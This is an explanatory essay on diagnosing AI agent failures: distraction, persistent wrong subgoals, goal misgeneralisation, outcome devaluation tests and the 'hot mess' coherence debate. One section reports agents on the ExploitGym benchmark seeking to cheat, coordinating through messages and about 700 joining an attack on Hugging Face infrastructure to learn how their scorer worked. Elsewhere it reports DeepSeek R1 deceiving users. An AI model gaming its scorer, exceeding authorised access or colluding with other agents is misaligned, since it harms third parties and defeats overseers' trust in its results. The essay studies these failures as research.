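The 67.3% figure is the best evidence that the key attracted the agent. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 58% to 77%, which is above the 50% expected if the agent chose between the paths at random. But the agent may have favoured the key's path for other reasons. The researchers could have checked this by counting how often the agent crossed the same square in the runs without a key, but they report no such count. About a quarter of the agent's moves were also non-optimal, so it may have visited both paths in some runs, which would raise the rate above 50% without any attraction to the key.

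The instructions are another possible cause. They include the rule that keys unlock doors, emphasize that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door, and show at every step whether it is carrying one. The agent may therefore collect a key just in case, or misapply the rule about doors. To rule this out, the researchers could tell the agent that the grid has no doors and that the key does nothing. If it still went out of its way for the key, a learned preference would be more likely. They could also replace the key with a symbol that has no such associations. If the agent went for the symbol just as often, the distraction would have little to do with keys.

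Even if the useless key did attract the agent, it didn't replace the agent's goal. In runs without a door, the agent picked up the key 17% of the time but failed to reach the goal only about 1% of the time, so it still reached the goal in nearly every run where it picked up the key.

### Reading the agent's map

Arghal and colleagues also used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read particular information from a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity just before and just after the model reasoned about its move, and trained a probe to predict from it whether any chosen square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. They then tested the probe on grids whose answers it hadn't seen.

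Before the model reasoned, the best probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, even on the largest grids, but it was much less precise about walls. The map was harder to read from the model's activity after reasoning, while a second probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. From the activity before reasoning, the second probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, which random guessing would almost never do. The model seems to represent a rough plan before reasoning and mainly the next step afterward.

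On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves would have been optimal if the probe's map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the agent's failures come from a mistaken picture of the grid, which would be weak competence. This figure has no chance baseline either. With only four possible moves, and often more than one good one, a bad move will sometimes look right on a wrong map by luck. The true grid also fits the agent's moves better overall than the probe's map does (about 87% against 82.5%), so the agent was evidently using information that the probe didn't recover.

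Being able to read the goal's location from the model doesn't prove that the goal drives the agent's actions. The prompt shows where the goal is, so the model could encode that location without acting on it, as it might encode the location of a wall far from its path. Okcu and colleagues' agents, for example, walked into walls that they had correctly reported.

A stronger test is to change the information and see whether the action changes. Arghal and colleagues took the model's activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else and inserted it into the current run. When they did this in one layer at a time, the chosen move didn't change in any of 456 attempts. Replacing the activity in every layer at once did change the move, but doing that for the whole grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The single-layer results don't prove that the model ignored the goal's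 location, because that information may be spread across many layers. So the experiment doesn't settle whether the agent uses the information the probe reads to choose its moves.

The probes also used only grids without keys, so they can't show whether the model represented the useless key as something like a goal. One could train the goal probe on ordinary grids and apply it to grids with a useless key. If the probe classified the key as a goal mainly in runs where the agent went to collect it, that would strengthen the case for a rival goal.

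### A tempting formula and an ignored answer

Roig (2025) read 900 runs by three models for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* In one task, the models had to use a database to find the total revenue from a group of customers. They needed only three of its six tables, and one column already held the revenue from each order. All three models sometimes multiplied this column by a price from an irrelevant table. This mistake caused all 10 of DeepSeek V3.1's failures in its 30 runs of the task.

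Roig compares this to "Chekhov's gun", the storytelling principle that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. The models may treat everything they see as if it were there for a reason. But clutter alone didn't cause the problem, since DeepSeek succeeded in all 30 runs of another task in which three of the four data files were irrelevant.

A false belief explains the difference better than an attraction to irrelevant tables. The revenue column was named "ORDER_AMT", which could easily be mistaken for the number of items ordered, and multiplying a quantity by a price is the normal way to calculate revenue. Llama 4 Maverick made nearly the same mistake once in a task that required every table, so no irrelevant table could have distracted it. Renaming the column "ORDER_REVENUE" would be an easy test. If the mistake disappeared, the models had misunderstood the data.

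Agents can also pass up things that should be very attractive. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, studied agents that could find ready-made solutions to their tasks. On one set of terminal tasks, the agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50% of those cases. On another set, in over 90% of attempts, they saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information, although some agents may have thought that using the solution was cheating. Either way, the behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong general drive to finish by the quickest route available.

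### Going back to the task

An agent that leaves its task for a distraction and then comes back has probably kept its goal. Failing to come back is harder to interpret. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, followed eleven models through 169 tasks in phone apps and marked each step that left the valid routes to the goal. The models returned after 56% to 86% of these departures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest return rate but completed the most tasks, 64%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating apps, returned about 80% of the time but completed only 10% to 15% of tasks.

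UI-TARS left the valid routes in about half of its steps, and many of these departures may have been slips that were easy to undo, so it would be strange to conclude that it cared more about its tasks. A better model makes fewer easy mistakes, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to notice or repair. Zhang and colleagues also counted every kind of departure, including plain errors. To compare how firmly two agents hold their goals, an investigator would have to distract them in the same way at the same point.

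*Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) comes closer to this with voice agents. A user interrupted each agent while it was reporting the results of a task, either asking it to pause or asking it a question. The agents' instructions required them to resume in both cases. On average, the five agents resumed after 74% of the pauses but only 49% of the questions, so the interruption alone can't explain the whole failure. Answering the question may have drawn the agent's attention away from the unfinished report, or made the conversation seem to have reached a natural end.

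An agent can resume a task without picking up in the right place. The Gemini agent resumed after 90% of the pauses, but its rate of leaving out required information after a pause was 43%. It seems to have kept its goal but lost its place. *Switch-SWE* (2026), which studies coding agents that switch between unfinished jobs, similarly distinguishes between losing the requirements of the original job and mixing in files and requirements from the other one. If the agent with the expense program returns from the changelog and writes nine of the ten missing tests, it has probably lost track of something. If it writes tests for the changelog, the other job has interfered. Neither mistake shows that the agent preferred working on the changelog.

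### How to recognise a learned preference

An investigator could give copies of the agent the same half-tested program, each with a different distraction: a page of random text, the note about the changelog, or the unrelated bug. If all three distractions do about the same damage, and the mistakes are scattered, such as a miscounted test in one run and a wrong function name in another, the agent probably has trouble working in a crowded context. The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number, because a confusing distraction can do more damage than random text even if it doesn't attract the agent, as happened when Gemini was given the question-like text.

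If the agent had learned a preference, one kind of thing would consistently distract it. It would leave its tests to pursue bugs in particular, across different projects and differently worded requests. It should also pursue them when doing so interferes with its tests, for instance by using up calls that the tests need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a clear example of this pattern. A simulated mouse that needs keys to open chests learns to value keys for their own sake and collects more than it can use.

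The agent may also think that the user would want the bug fixed. The investigator can check this by telling it that other bugs are outside the job. Suppose this instruction stops 90% of agents that had misjudged the user's wishes but only 40% of those with a preference for fixing bugs. If the agent works on the bug anyway, that result is six times as likely (0.60 / 0.10) under a preference for fixing bugs as under a misjudgment.

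If the agent then goes back and writes the ten missing tests, it has also kept the goal it was given. It could have a real preference for fixing bugs and still finish the job, but that preference would do more harm in a project that always has more bugs to fix.

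## Persistently pursuing the wrong subgoal

An agent still has ten tests to write for its expense program. It decides that it needs realistic receipts to test with, so it starts building a receipt generator. When a library won't install, the agent writes a replacement. When the generator runs too slowly, it rewrites the slow part, and when some of the amounts come out garbled, it tracks down the fault. By the end of the run, the agent has built an excellent receipt generator but hasn't written any of the ten tests.

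A failure like this can reveal more about an agent's goals than looping or stopping early, because general incompetence is a poor explanation for it. Suppose, for illustration, that an incompetent agent gets past each of the three obstacles 20% of the time, a capable agent does so 80% of the time, and the outcomes are independent. The incompetent agent would get past all three in 0.8% of runs and the capable one in 51%, a likelihood ratio of 64 in favor of the capable agent.

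That ratio counts only against general incompetence. A misdirected goal would explain the run, for instance if the agent likes building tools or wants to look thorough, but so would several other causes that leave the agent's skills intact:

- The agent may falsely believe that the missing tests can't run without generated receipts.
- It may have settled on the generator early and carried on because its history is now full of work on it.
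- Building test data may be a habit, which the word "test" sets off whether or not anybody needs the data.
- It may have misread the request and think that the user asked for a generator.

Checking the agent's work step by step probably wouldn't reveal that its subgoal is wrong, since each step is sound. Some developers train models to score individual steps of reasoning, but according to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the evidence for these models comes mainly from mathematics. That evidence doesn't show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long run.

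### The coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment on agents skilfully pursuing the wrong goal used a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent started at the left of each level, had to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

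This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin example to explain how a model can learn the wrong lesson from training.

As long as the coin stayed at the end, an agent that wanted the coin and an agent that wanted to go right would have behaved identically, so even a million successful runs would not have been evidence for one explanation over the other. The two explanations predict different behavior once the coin is moved.

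| The agent | Coin at the end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| Can play and aims for the coin | Gets the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Can play and aims for the right-hand end | Gets the coin | Runs to the end, with or without the coin |
| Can't cope with a changed level | Gets the coin | Gets stuck or dies |

The success rate alone is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, trained an agent in the same way on 100,000 levels. When the coin was moved, the agent still got it in 59.13% of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because even an agent that isn't seeking the coin will often run into it. The study suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

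Missing the coin is much more informative about the agent's goal than getting it. Suppose an agent that wanted the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and one that ignored it would get it in 55.5%. Getting the coin would favour the hypothesis that the agent wants it by only 1.7 to 1, while missing it would favour the hypothesis that the agent ignores it by 8.9 to 1.

An investigator can also score a failed run by how well the agent achieved a different goal it may have been pursuing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* did this with simulated mice that had learned to find cheese in the corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the training methods that did worse at getting mice to the cheese did better at getting them to the corner, although no mouse had been rewarded for reaching the corner itself. Mice that were simply bad at mazes would have scored badly on both.

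Langosco and colleagues reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, which made agents much more likely to pursue it. A network of this kind could evidently learn to go for the coin, but the original training did not reward it for distinguishing the coin from the end of the level.

### What the coin leaves open

An agent that wanted the coin but always expected to find it at the end would also run right. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. An agent that wanted the coin and expected it beside the wall should have stopped to look there, so this is some evidence against the false-belief explanation.

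The same experiment shows that looking for goals inside a model can mislead. The agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward to expect. The estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted that it would stop at the wall.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single agent that failed both through incompetence and by skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner through a course full of obstacles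 and collected repeated penalties. The agent could see the penalties, and it would have done better by standing still.

The remedy depends on which of these failures an agent has. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a more accurate model of the world should make fewer mistakes from incompetence, but if it plans towards the wrong goal, better predictions help it reach that goal.

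Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could achieve the intended goal in the new situation after a little extra training or a better prompt. This excludes agents that lack the skill. But they say the model doesn't have to represent the wrong goal internally or desire it. Their definition can therefore include failures caused by a habit or a false belief, which someone diagnosing a failed run needs to distinguish from a misdirected goal.

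In one example, Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, was given a prompt with ten sample conversations in which it had to ask for two unknown values before working out a sum. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values. Ten examples in the prompt were enough to produce this pointless step, with no change to the model itself.

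### Strategies locked in by early context

An agent's own history can supply examples in much the same way. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, describe "in-context locking", in which an agent fixes on early assumptions or habits and then explores only a narrow range of familiar actions. This is probably the strongest explanation for pursuing a wrong subgoal that doesn't assume the agent has a wrong goal. An agent may keep working on its receipt generator because its last 200 messages were about the generator, and still use all its skill to fix the generator's faults.

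Luo and colleagues tested five models in simulated worlds with hidden rules. In one, the agent moved around a grid of letters and had to work out what each letter did. The letter A, for example, gave two points if the agent's total steps were divisible by three, and otherwise took one away. An agent that concluded early that A always takes away a point could base the rest of its exploration on that mistake.

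The paper's statistical evidence for locking comes from one model, GLM-4.5. Token entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when one is nearly certain. The model's median token entropy fell over the course of a run in all three worlds, then rose near the end, when the model was writing its final answer.

Falling token entropy doesn't directly show that the agent's actions became less varied. A model can become more certain about how to write a "move" command while still moving to a different square each time. It should also become more certain as it learns the rules, though learning is an unlikely explanation in the grid world, where GLM-4.5's best average score at any of the tested step limits was 7.30 out of 100. A count of the different actions and hypotheses the agent tried would have been better evidence.

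Locking can't explain every failure. GLM-4.5 scored only 34.4 even when the grid had just one hidden rule and the agent could explore without limit. Luo and colleagues therefore list gaps in basic ability as a separate cause of failure.

Luo and colleagues also tried a remedy. When the history approached the model's limit, the harness deleted everything except the original instructions and prompted the agent to read its own notes. They report that this made better use of a larger number of steps than letting the agent continue. The result is consistent with locking, but the improvement could also come from removing clutter, and an agent's notes can carry a wrong assumption past the deletion.

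In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found a clearer case of past behaviour driving present behaviour. DeepSeek R1 deceived its users in one of their tests, apparently to stay consistent with earlier actions in its history. The researchers had written those actions, so the model had never actually taken them. The other models they studied didn't do this.

A clean history helped the trading agents that had failed to leave their profit phase, and it would be useful to try one with the agent in the receipt generator run too. If that agent then writes its tests, something in its history had kept it working on the generator. If it starts a second generator, a habit or a misdirected goal becomes more likely.

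### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have a test for whether an animal acts for the sake of a result. A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that comes out, or because pressing has become an automatic response to the lever. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food for free. They then made some rats averse to the food they had worked for and the others averse to the free food. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever, but no food came out.

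The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less. The other rats had an equally strong aversion to the free food, so feeling ill or disliking food in general can't explain the difference. The rats got no food during the test, so they couldn't learn then that the lever now produced something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

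Psychologists call this outcome devaluation. They treat the animal's behaviour as goal-directed if the animal stops and as a habit if it continues. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed less for a flavour after 45 minutes of free access to it. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that animals with extensive training often keep pressing.

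A result like that means little unless the animal has registered the change. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats kept pressing a lever for food that had been paired with illness, but they visited the place where the food arrived less often, so they evidently knew that the food had lost its appeal.

Early steps in a sequence can be especially slow to change. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. After an injection made them ill, they performed the second action less often but the first as often as before. They cut back on the first only if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test. Subgoals are also early steps, so an agent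 may keep pursuing one even after receiving the information that makes it pointless.

### Devaluing a subgoal

An experiment by Shah and colleagues comes close to a devaluation test. In a simple grid game, an agent earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields protected it from monsters but earned nothing. One agent trained only on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields worthless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on longer games picked up shields about as often as random play would.

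To try this with the receipt generator, an investigator could restore the run to a point partway through, add a folder of ready-made receipts covering every test, and tell the agent that the user will discard the generator. Another copy should get a similar message about something unrelated, such as a folder of logos, to match the aversion to free food. The investigator should also have the agent use one of the receipts in a test, since the thirsty rats had to taste the sugar water again before they changed their first step.

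If the agent drops the generator and writes the tests, it was treating the generator as a means to something else. It may have believed that the tests needed the generator, or that the user wanted it. The result doesn't show what the agent ultimately wanted, because an agent that aimed to finish quickly or get a good score would also drop the generator. Nor does it show that the agent plans ahead. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), an agent could pass this kind of check by storing which outcomes usually follow from its situation and looking up what they are worth now.

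Suppose instead that the agent agrees that nobody needs the generator but keeps building it. A misread instruction or a false belief about the tests would then be a poor explanation. An animal psychologist would probably call this a habit, while somebody worried about AI might conclude that the agent had come to value the generator for its own sake. Devaluation can't distinguish these two explanations, because in both cases the behaviour no longer depends on the tests.

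A new obstacle might show whether the agent wants the generator or is acting from habit. If the investigator blocks the command that builds the generator, an agent acting from habit should keep issuing the command or give up. An agent that wants the generator should look for another way to build it, since trying different means to the same end is a sign of purpose. An agent that persists because of its history might also find another way, so the investigator would need to repeat the test with a clean history.

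The agent may also have carried on simply because it had not connected the ready-made receipts with the purpose of its generator. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a similar dispute over whether patients who keep acting after an outcome is devalued have unusually strong habits or a weak grasp of which action earns which outcome. It cites five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through very long training, which the researchers took as support for the second explanation. The paper also warns that an AI agent could solve a simple devaluation task in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about the mechanism.

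### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators meant every task to be possible, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into this way. Many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

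According to OpenAI's early account, reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. In August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) instead concluded that the main purpose of the attack seemed to be learning how the benchmark's scorer worked. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

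METR had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the specified flaw. But they had read the paper about the benchmark, and they made this enormous effort because they mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

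The false belief explains why the agents cared about the scorer, but not what they were trying to achieve. An agent that wanted to follow its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible. These agents instead tried to make a forbidden solution look legitimate, which suggests that they wanted to pass. This is reward-seeking, a misdirected goal in which an agent pursues a high score instead of the work the score is meant to measure.

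The agents probably didn't misread their instructions, because they often acknowledged that their actions were out of bounds. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Incompetence is an even less likely explanation, given how many obstacles they overcame.

Some agents also dropped a subgoal once it stopped being useful, as we would expect if they were pursuing it for the sake of a score. One prepared an experiment to learn more about the scorer, then removed it minutes before submitting because it judged that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. Another hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its task. It seemed to lose interest after other agents found no connection, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of budget.

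Other behaviour doesn't fit an agent pursuing its own score. Many agents put their own runs at risk to gather information for the rest. They had little to lose if they thought they had already spoiled their own chances, as some did, but at least one agreed to end its run with a very large budget left. Agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain this. An agent that arrived when hundreds of others were already attacking Hugging Face found a strategy in the messages it read, so in-context locking could have operated across the whole group.

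The counts of motives are also weaker evidence than they look. METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which assigned them, was one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single unreleased model and had read each other's messages, so their 97 expressions of interest in the scorer aren't independent observations.

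Even an accurate record of what agents say can mislead us about why they act. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email and gave it documents showing that the main client used the company's product for mass surveillance. The model often added a warning to investors and gave many reasons for doing so. Ethics wasn't the reason it gave most often, but removing the ethically troubling details reduced the warnings from 65% of runs to 35%, the largest effect of any single change.

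METR couldn't run experiments like this on the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from research use. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Training may have rewarded the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, without making the answers more accurate. Another possible explanation is goal misgeneralisation. An agent that has only ever done tasks with a reliable scorer has had no reason to distinguish doing the task from getting a passing score, just as the CoinRun agent had no reason to distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

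An investigator could separate the two aims in a similar model by giving it an impossible task in a sealed environment, along with a forbidden way to get the answer, and telling it truthfully that nobody will check how it got the answer. An agent that wants a high score should use the forbidden method, submit the answer immediately and stop investigating the scorer. An agent that wants to do the task as instructed should report that it can't. In another copy of the environment, the investigator could tell the agent that the run won't receive a score. If the agent still tries to find out how the scorer works, habit or the influence of its earlier context is a better explanation than a desire to pass.

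## Whether repeated runs fail in the same way

An agent with a stable but wrong goal should usually pursue it again when someone repeats the task. An engineer can therefore run a failed task thirty times from the same starting point and compare the results. Failures that differ from run to run look like chance variation in the words and actions the model chose. If every run ends with the same wrong result, the cause is systematic, but it could be a wrong goal, a false belief, a missing skill or a faulty harness.

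Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 "hot mess theory" is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. If so, failures should become more scattered as AI improves. His first evidence was a survey of 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

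The six disagreed widely about coherence, however, and Sohl-Dickstein notes that people may see a clever creature as incoherent because they can't follow its plans. An agent can also become more effective as it becomes less coherent. If its ability grows from 10 units to 100 while the share it applies coherently falls from 80% to 40%, the amount it applies coherently still rises from 8 units to 40.

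### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the survey's opinions with measurements. Theirs are the experiments that Anthropic published in support of the theory, and Sohl-Dickstein was one of the researchers. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the tasks $i$:

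$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

At 0, the model makes the same errors every time. At 1, all of its error comes from variation between runs.

For programming tasks, each automatic check of the agent's code gets a score $y$ of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If $\bar{y}$ is the average score over all the runs, the squared bias is $(1-\bar{y})^2$ and the variance is the average of $(y-\bar{y})^2$.

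Suppose two agents each write ten of the twenty tests for the expense program in every run, and a function passes if it has a test. Agent A always leaves out the same ten functions, while Agent B leaves out ten chosen at random each time.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per function | 1 for ten functions, 0 for the other ten | 0.5 for every function |
| Squared bias | 0.50 | 0.25 |
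| Variance | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.50 |

With pass-or-fail scores, a check with pass rate $\bar{y}$ has variance $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$ and total error $1-\bar{y}$. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so for a single check it equals the pass rate. An agent that fails a check in all thirty runs therefore scores 0, even if it fails in a different way each time.

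Multiple-choice questions are more informative because they record which wrong answer the model gave. With squared errors, a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, while one that picks randomly among three wrong answers scores one third. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on differences between probability distributions, but using squared errors produced similar patterns.

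### Longer runs have less consistent errors

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions; MMLU, which tests general knowledge; and SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software. They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

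Each question had at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, these were three answers to each of ten versions of the prompt, which contained different worked examples. Some of the variance on those tasks may therefore come from the different examples rather than from chance.

The researchers sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned on average, or by the number of actions for SWE-bench. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the run on every type of task. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence on the shortest runs and the steepest rise as runs got longer, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

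The formula doesn't guarantee this result, because an agent that always failed its longest tasks would have an error-incoherence of 0 on them. The rise on SWE-bench means that when an agent failed a check on a longer task, it was more likely to have passed that check in another run. A lapse of attention, a lucky guess or a weak goal could explain these mixed results, but a complete lack of skill can't.

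Hägele and colleagues therefore predict that advanced AI systems will tend to fail at complex tasks through accidents rather than by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody trained them to have.

### Harder questions or longer reasoning?

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with longer reasoning. SWE-bench runs split by number of actions gave the same result.

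Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't be the full explanation. But reasoning length wasn't assigned at random, so it may be correlated with scattered errors without causing them. A model may reason for longer in one run because it runs into a difficulty or finds two plausible answers, and the same uncertainty would make its final answer less predictable. Some questions may also have only one answer that a short argument can support, but several that a long argument can.

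Another experiment by Hägele and colleagues supports this interpretation. When they gave the models larger reasoning budgets on GPQA, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made a model's answers inconsistent, larger budgets should have increased error-incoherence. An unusually long run is better treated as a sign that the agent was struggling than that it had lost its goal.

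### Larger models and averaged answers

The evidence on model size is mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones had lower error-incoherence on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose noisily with size. It also tended to rise with size on the hardest questions for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models.

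Variance's share of the error rose most clearly with model size in a toy experiment. Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a four-dimensional, bowl-shaped function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers infer that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

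*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the small models were biased because they were trying to copy the right steps and lacked the ability, so the fall in bias shows growing skill rather than improving goals. The variance in the experiment must also have come from starting the models at different points, not from repeating the same task, because the models always chose their most probable output.

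Averaging several answers, known as ensembling, reduces variance much more reliably. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers on GPQA. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, so its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging 32 answers reduces the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 9%, so most of the remaining error is consistent even though the model hasn't changed.

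Agents usually can't average their actions across runs, because they can't take back an email or a payment. Combining their final answers may not help much either. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that required searching several documents, and ran each question ten times. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Mehta's explanation is that an early wrong step tends to commit the agent to the same wrong answer, so voting corrects fewer errors than it would if the runs were independent.

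### What the measure leaves out

A model's total error can be tiny even when most of it is variance. A critic gave the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, and asked why anyone should conclude that it won't coherently pursue harmful goals. One of the researchers replied on the forum that this would still be a much better situation, because any unintended goal the model pursued would differ between copies and over time.

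That answer is reasonable for frequent errors but not for rare, serious ones. Suppose an agent does its job properly in 99 runs out of 100, and in the other run it skilfully breaks into a server to get a better score. Its pass rate is 99%, so its error-incoherence is also 99%, even though it pursued a wrong goal throughout the only run that failed. In OpenAI's July tests, only about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If all the agents had been working on one task, over 95% of that misbehaviour would have counted as variance.

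Another of the researchers accepted part of this point in the discussion under the critical reply. The paper measures whether errors are consistent between runs, not whether the errors within one run fit together. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that "some of the writing overstates some of the implications to alignment", especially for superintelligence.

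The critical reply gave two examples, a rock and a broken model that repeats one answer. The researchers conceded that the broken model would count as coherent, but said that a rock can't be scored until somebody specifies what it is supposed to do. Their response doesn't show that consistency is a sign of purpose, since the broken model has no more purpose than the rock.

Another criticism is that the paper ignores AI systems that hide their goals. The researchers replied that such a system would count as biased because it would consistently bring about something nobody intended. This is true once the system acts on its hidden goal, but while it behaves well in tests, that goal adds nothing to the measured bias, and the system's ordinary mistakes may look like harmless noise.

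The critical reply also says that in most of the experiments, coherence stayed level or rose with model size. One of the researchers responded by pointing to the survey and the toy experiment, where larger or more intelligent systems were clearly less coherent. Both have weaknesses, so the results from language models deserve more weight, and those results don't support a general trend in either direction. After the exchange, Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and coherence as inconsistent and the effect of longer runs as their most robust finding.

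They also acknowledge a limit to their conclusion. They think their tasks rewarded the right things, and they warn that consistent errors could come to dominate where training rewards the wrong ones. A science question with four options gives a model few opportunities to pursue a rival goal. ExploitGym was a much better place to look for one because it gave its agents tools, impossible tasks and a score.

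### The same mistake without a wrong goal

Agents can repeat an error because they misread the task in the same way each time, as Mehta found in *Confident and Wrong* (2026). Four models tried to fix 50 software faults from SWE-bench, with five runs for each fault. In one case, Astropy, a library for astronomers, was converting a certain kind of data without warning. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought it had to keep the old behaviour and add a warning. It spent 30 to 50 steps on each of its five runs and submitted an incorrect fix every time. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way but took only about seven steps.

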